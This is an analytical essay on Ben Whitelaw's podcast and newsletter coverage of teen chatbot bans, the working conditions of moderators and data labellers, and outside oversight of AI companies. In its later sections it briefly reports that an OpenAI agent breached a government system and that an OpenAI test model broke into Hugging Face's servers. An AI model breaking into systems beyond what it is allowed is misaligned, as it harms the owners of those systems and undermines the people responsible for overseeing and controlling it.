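He had described such a panel a year earlier, in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Smells Like Teen Safety*. Instagram's new teen accounts let parents see who was messaging their child but not read the messages, and under-16s needed a parent's permission to make an account public. A list of contacts might help a parent spot a stranger, but it is much less useful with a chatbot, because the danger is in what the chatbot writes.

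Whitelaw asked Masnick how parents could provide the glass of wine. Masnick described Candice Odgers, a researcher who goes through Instagram with her children and talks about what they see there. He thought parents could also explain how an app might manipulate users or sell them things, and he wanted every child to have an adult they could go to after making a mistake.

Neither comparison with alcohol rules out an age limit. Prohibition applied to adults too. The parents in Whitelaw's example pour the wine even though British shops can't sell alcohol to anyone under 18. Similarly, Character.AI could refuse accounts to minors, and parents who wanted to introduce the app could do so on their own accounts. The parents also know from experience roughly what one glass will do, but few of them know that about months of conversation with an AI character.

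That uncertainty is a large part of the case for a ban. Pursuit's *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards* describes companion chatbots as a "massive population-level experiment on adolescent attachment", run with algorithms that favour engagement over safety. According to ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), 72 percent of American teenagers have tried an AI chatbot. The campaign group also documented sexual exploitation, manipulation and violence on children's Character.AI accounts. Its examples don't show how common such conversations are, but waiting for long-term studies would leave children on the product.

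Privacy is the other difficulty. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents is unlikely to discuss those chats with them. Masnick's approach would probably work best in families where children already talk to their parents, and worst for an isolated child like the one in the Peralta lawsuit. Masnick might reply that a ban doesn't give that child anyone to talk to either, and he thinks these tools help some young people.

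Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the week of Character.AI's announcement. Masnick said the bill would ban under-18s from using any chatbot and, if read broadly, could ban them from search engines too. He thought it was badly drafted. A narrower law covering only companion apps might not apply to the general assistant Adam Raine was using. Whitelaw mostly joked about the two senators, but he seriously complained that children had very little say in any of these proposals.

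### Did Whitelaw change his mind?

Whitelaw was already sceptical of the age-checking technology that a ban needs. In Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Teen But Not Heard*, from June 2025, he discussed Australia's trial of age assurance with the technology writer Bridget Todd. He called the existing tools "hit and miss" and compared the trial's upbeat early summary to marking your own homework. He also said it wasn't enough for the technology to work for 80 percent of people. Todd objected that age checks make everyone hand over more personal data, and Whitelaw agreed that there were trade-offs.

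In that episode he said companies' youth councils felt like good publicity, because nobody hears what comes of them. In October he still wasn't sure how the councils worked, but he thought it was right to hear from teenagers and wondered whether OpenAI would set one up.

Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *The Haidt of Hypocrisy*, from September 2025, covered academics' criticism of Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames phones and social media for children's worsening mental health. The book's proposals include a minimum age of 16 and age verification. Whitelaw admitted that he hadn't read the book, but wondered whether people would one day hold it responsible for "wrong turns" in regulation.

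Later in the episode, Whitelaw and Masnick discussed a woman in rural China who kept taking medical advice from the chatbot DeepSeek after her daughter had told her it wasn't safe. An age limit would not help her, because she is an adult. Whitelaw observed that discussion of AI safety had concentrated on children, and that it is very hard to regulate an adult who chooses to use a product this way.

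On 15 January 2026 Whitelaw discussed a possible ban on social media for under-16s in Britain. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had opposed the idea in December but had since said he was open to it, a change Whitelaw called a "mini U-turn" made under pressure from other parties. Whitelaw was impressed that the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity founded by the family of a girl who died by suicide, opposed a ban and thought it could do more harm than good. He concluded on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that Starmer had probably been right at first, when he preferred to control harmful content with the government's existing powers.

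Whitelaw also cited a new study of more than 100,000 Australian children, which he hadn't yet read but Masnick had just summarised for him. The children with the worst mental health tended to be those who used social media a great deal or not at all. This correlation doesn't show what would happen if a government removed moderate users from social media.

Whitelaw's view of bans thus seems to have stayed much the same, but the January argument doesn't fully apply to chatbots. The charity's case, as Masnick reported it, relied partly on the support that LGBTQ and neurodiverse children find among their peers online, and a companion chatbot doesn't connect them with peers. Whitelaw never said that Character.AI was wrong to exclude minors. He noted that campaigners had wanted the change for a while and asked what else parents could do. If his 80 percent standard applies to Character.AI's age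 checks, he has reason to doubt that the exclusion will work, whether or not he agrees with it in principle.

Later episodes add little about Whitelaw's own position. In 2026 Masnick recorded two Techdirt episodes without him that touched on chatbots, *Age Against The Machine* with the legal scholar Jess Miers and *The Human Element In The Room* with the First Amendment lawyer Ari Cohn. Whitelaw returned that June for Techdirt's *Generous To A Default*, about Meta's content settings for teenagers.

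### The rules in late 2026

Character.AI's exclusion of minors began as company policy, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists its start date as 25 November 2025. In October 2025 the regulator legally required several companion chatbot companies to explain how they protect children from sexual and self-harm content. Pursuit also described forthcoming Australian industry codes that would restrict what chatbots can discuss with minors.

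Britain's position is less settled, since it is still doubtful whether the Online Safety Act covers a teenager's private conversation with a chatbot.

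## Who does safety work at AI companies: staff, contractors and outside oversight

Lawmakers have not settled what a chatbot may say to a teenager, so for now that depends largely on workers whom users never meet. Some write the rules a model should follow, while others label the examples that engineers train it on or investigate accounts that misuse it. Whitelaw's newsletter has a section about these workers, and he was already writing about them when chatbots were still a minor subject for him.

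### A moderator, some founders and a vacancy

The People section of Whitelaw's *The week in content moderation* (edition #215, 2023) begins with Richard Mathenge, a former Sama worker who had helped train ChatGPT's model. In May 2023, Mathenge helped form the African Content Moderators Union, which Whitelaw called the first collective of its kind. Whitelaw was plainly delighted that TIME had just named Mathenge one of the 100 most influential people in AI, on a list that also included the researchers Timnit Gebru and Rumman Chowdhury and the musician Grimes.

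He added that others on the list besides Mathenge were "from the trust and safety space", meaning several founders of Anthropic and the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. This was a loose use of the term. Trust and safety staff mostly deal with people who abuse a product and the users they hurt, whereas Anthropic's founders were known for worrying about whether a powerful model would do what its makers intended. A researcher in San Francisco and a moderator in Nairobi could both say they worked in safety, but their pay, their risk of getting ill from the job and almost everything else about their work would differ.

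Whitelaw's job of the week was leading OpenAI's policy work and partnerships in the UK. He noted that the advert gave no salary but that there was already "a ton of interest". The person hired would represent the company to outsiders rather than protect users directly, but Whitelaw evidently thought people who worked in moderation might want to work for an AI company.

### What the contractors do

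When Facebook or Instagram users report a violent video, they expect someone to review it and, if necessary, take it down, Ngugi (2026) writes in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*. Sama, which had its headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi, used to supply most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein (2023) in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*.

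Labellers also judge one item after another, but engineers use thousands of their judgments to train a model. For each picture, video or passage of text, the labeller records which categories from a list apply. To build a filter that stops a chatbot describing child abuse, engineers need examples of such descriptions, which somebody has to read first. If a labeller keeps making the same mistake, the model can learn it and may then repeat it for every user, whereas a moderator's mistake affects one post.

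Moderating platforms and training algorithms can both expose people to horrible material all day. In *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, Odongo describes serious psychological harm from both kinds of work at Sama. Hellerstein describes a moderator she calls Wabe, a former university science teacher who saw friends' faces in the material he was moderating only a few weeks after he started at Sama.

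Some reviewers can blur an image or remove its colour to soften the effect, although RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) mentions an Australian study that cast doubt on how well this works. Neither option would be much help to a labeller who has to read text.

### What happened to Sama

Whitelaw also covered allegations against Sama in the same edition. Two former workers had told openDemocracy that the company protected an employee who allegedly raped two colleagues, then sacked one of the victims. They also criticised a company counsellor who, one of them said, had repeatedly urged her to forgive the man. Both former workers were already involved in one of several lawsuits against Meta in Kenya.

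That week Moses Kuria, Kenya's trade minister, reportedly said that Sama would hire more than 2,000 people to label images and videos for machine learning. Whitelaw put this directly after the allegations and wrote, "Let's hope the standard of care for workers has improved." He was right to raise this, because Sama had stopped moderating for Meta in March, and reporters covering working conditions in social media could easily have overlooked the company just as it was expanding its AI work.

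Despite its expansion, Sama was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets by November 2026. TIME reported this on 9 November in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026), based on a letter to creditors. Whitelaw included the story in his podcast four days later.

Sama itself blames the lawsuits for its liquidation, and a failing company has a reason to blame the people suing it. But the liquidation makes it more urgent to decide who owes these workers anything. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers want someone to answer for conditions they call exploitative. If only the contractor is responsible, there may be very little left for them to claim.

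A client decides what moderators must look at and how much it will pay for the work, and both affect how much care a contractor can provide. This applies to an AI company that buys labels as well as to Meta, though Meta could argue that another company hired these moderators, managed them and chose their counsellors. Ngugi's article appeared eight days after TIME's and describes pressure on Meta.

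### From platforms to AI companies

Like Sama, better-paid safety staff have been moving from online platforms to AI work. Dave Willner worked on content policy at Facebook and built Airbnb's community policy team before becoming OpenAI's head of trust and safety, a post he left in July 2023. Ryn Linthicum, a guest on Thorn's *Safe Space*, went from TikTok to AI safety work at Anthropic.

By 2026 OpenAI was also advertising for the sort of investigators a social network employs. The *Content Integrity Analyst* advert, which expired in May, was for experienced people to investigate complex cases and to apply and develop the company's usage policy. The team is part of customer support, and its stated aims include "reducing material harm and mitigating catastrophic risks". That combination makes Whitelaw's loose vocabulary in 2023 seem a little less unusual.

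According to RMIT, social media companies have meanwhile outsourced much of their review work and shrunk their trust and safety teams, and they are now replacing many moderators with AI. In July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts in Singapore. Meta wants to rely less on outside moderation firms and more on AI systems, the kind of software that labellers help to build.

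At X, Elon Musk dismantled much of the moderation operation, and the company dropped the vendor it had used to detect CSAM. NBC later found hundreds of posts an hour advertising CSAM, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). X said it would use its own technology in place of the vendor's. At xAI, half of the 12 co-founders had left by February 2026, according to *One week in AI safety* (2026), though that figure alone is weak evidence about safety work there.

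AI companies may not have jobs for everyone the platforms let go. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She calls the estimate rough, and it depends on who counts as a safety worker. Rachel Guevara, a vice president at the outsourcing firm TaskUs, said at TrustCon in 2024 that vendors now do most trust and safety work. Her employer sells that work and was sponsoring the episode, but if she is roughly right, a count of AI companies' own staff leaves out people like Mathenge.

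### Optimism in 2024, silence in 2025

At the end of the 2024 live show, John Perrino of the Stanford Internet Observatory asked the panel what gave them hope. Masnick said people had been worried the year before, after a wave of layoffs, but now seemed more optimistic. He mentioned new open-source tools and "really exciting" uses of generative AI. Whitelaw said "Agreed" and called the panel's answers a nice reflection.

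This is weak evidence for his view of the profession, since a host thanking his panel is unlikely to disagree with them. But Guevara had noticed the same change of mood, and the conference had grown from about 300 people in its first year to about 1,350. Masnick's optimism was also about tools, and tools can improve while jobs are cut. Two years later, TikTok gave new technology as a reason for its cuts in Dublin.

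Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, went to TrustCon in July 2025 and found a sound bath and panels on nudify tools, age checks and automated moderation. He argued that companies had cut staff and weakened their rules. For more than half a year, he had waited for one leader in the field to object publicly by resigning, writing an article or speaking to a reporter on the record, but nobody had.

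Newton blamed the retreat on conservative pressure in the United States and on Musk's example, which he thought Mark Zuckerberg had followed more cautiously at Meta. He also blamed the Digital Services Act, which he wrote had clear benefits but helped turn an idealistic profession into "a dull compliance regime". Platforms could relax wherever the law required less of them. He feared that trust and safety would come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to serve people but mainly protects the company.

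Workers gave Platformer several reasons for keeping quiet. They feared losing their jobs and receiving the threats that people in the field get. On stage with Whitelaw in 2024, Alice Hunsberger wouldn't say where she lived because she had received death threats over her work. Other workers told Platformer that their jobs had hardly changed, because new child safety laws kept them busy building age checks and systems to detect grooming.

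That last reply answers part of his complaint, since a grooming detector protects children just as well if a lawyer asked for it. But a team that exists to satisfy the law will probably do only what the law requires, which in the United States doesn't include addressing most hate speech.

In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, Hunsberger called Newton's article "unnecessarily adversarial" and said such coverage is exactly why people in the field feel unsafe talking to the press. Newton replied that content moderators had been his heroes for years and that he had wanted to challenge the industry's leaders. The distinction between moderators and leaders matters because a well-known executive can afford to resign much more easily than a contractor in Nairobi can.

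Masnick recorded Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Live at TrustCon 2025* (2025) with Hunsberger and the First Amendment lawyer Ashkhen Kazaryan while Whitelaw stayed at home with a new baby. Hunsberger's objection isn't Whitelaw's, and the episode doesn't include Whitelaw's answer to Newton. Hunsberger said that trust and safety teams put their companies' values into action, even when outsiders dislike those values. If so, a team can't do much to defend safety work against an owner who doesn't want it, and Newton was asking the staff to fix a problem that starts above them.

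Whitelaw was friendly towards Newton when he had him on the podcast in February 2026, introducing him as a "Scoop Machine" with an excellent newsletter. Whitelaw came closest to Newton's concern that July, when he joined the roundtable on how the profession could tell its story better, though that is a gentler aim than publicly criticising an employer.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, has since done roughly what Newton asked of platform staff. According to *One week in AI safety*, he resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril".

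### The Paris Call, New York and Australia

If staff seldom speak in public, outsiders need another way to find out what is going wrong. The list for Whitelaw's Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode of 13 November 2026 included three attempts or promises to provide one. His guest, Dex Hunter-Torricke, had worked at Facebook, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. He has since founded the Center for Tomorrow.

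The French presidency published the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. AI companies signed it, but a safety group complained that it "lacks teeth", according to a report from The Next Web on the episode's list. Regulators can't enforce the companies' promises because they are voluntary, though breaking them may embarrass a company.

New York's AI safety law goes further than agreements that companies can decline to sign. TechCrunch reported on 10 November that OpenAI and Anthropic faced new oversight under the law.

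Reuters reported that Australia would create a regulator and require companies to report AI breaches, in response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government system.

A reporting rule like Australia's still depends on staff inside the company to notice an incident, recognise that it is serious and persuade a manager to report it. An independent assessment avoids some of this difficulty, although the assessors usually need the company to give them access. One example is the evaluation group METR's assessment of Anthropic, discussed in the extended episode.

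The show notes don't record what Whitelaw or Hunter-Torricke thought of the three measures. They do show how far the programme had moved from content moderation, since nothing on the main list except Sama's liquidation had much to do with it.

AI companies also featured prominently in other episodes. The February episode, Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Let Fly the Claudes of War with Casey Newton* (2026), opened with Anthropic "rapidly rewriting its policies", as Whitelaw put it, before turning to Discord's retreat on age verification and a British fine for Reddit. At TrustCon in July, three of the five links in Techdirt's *Live At TrustCon 2026* (2026) were about the OpenAI test model that had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident that involved no harmful post for a moderator to remove.

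Whitelaw's coverage has widened from harmful content to the safety of AI systems in general, but he still covers the older subjects. When Masnick returned for the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *Make America Break Again*, he and Whitelaw listed the Anthropic chief executive's renewed promise to pace AI development alongside a letter from teenagers on online safety councils and a study of social media bans. The extended version was entirely about CSAM, including a Guardian story that reports of AI-related material had risen by 8,400 percent in two years. Guests may explain some of the change, since Newton and Hunter-Torricke each filled in for Masnick on an episode that opened with AI companies.
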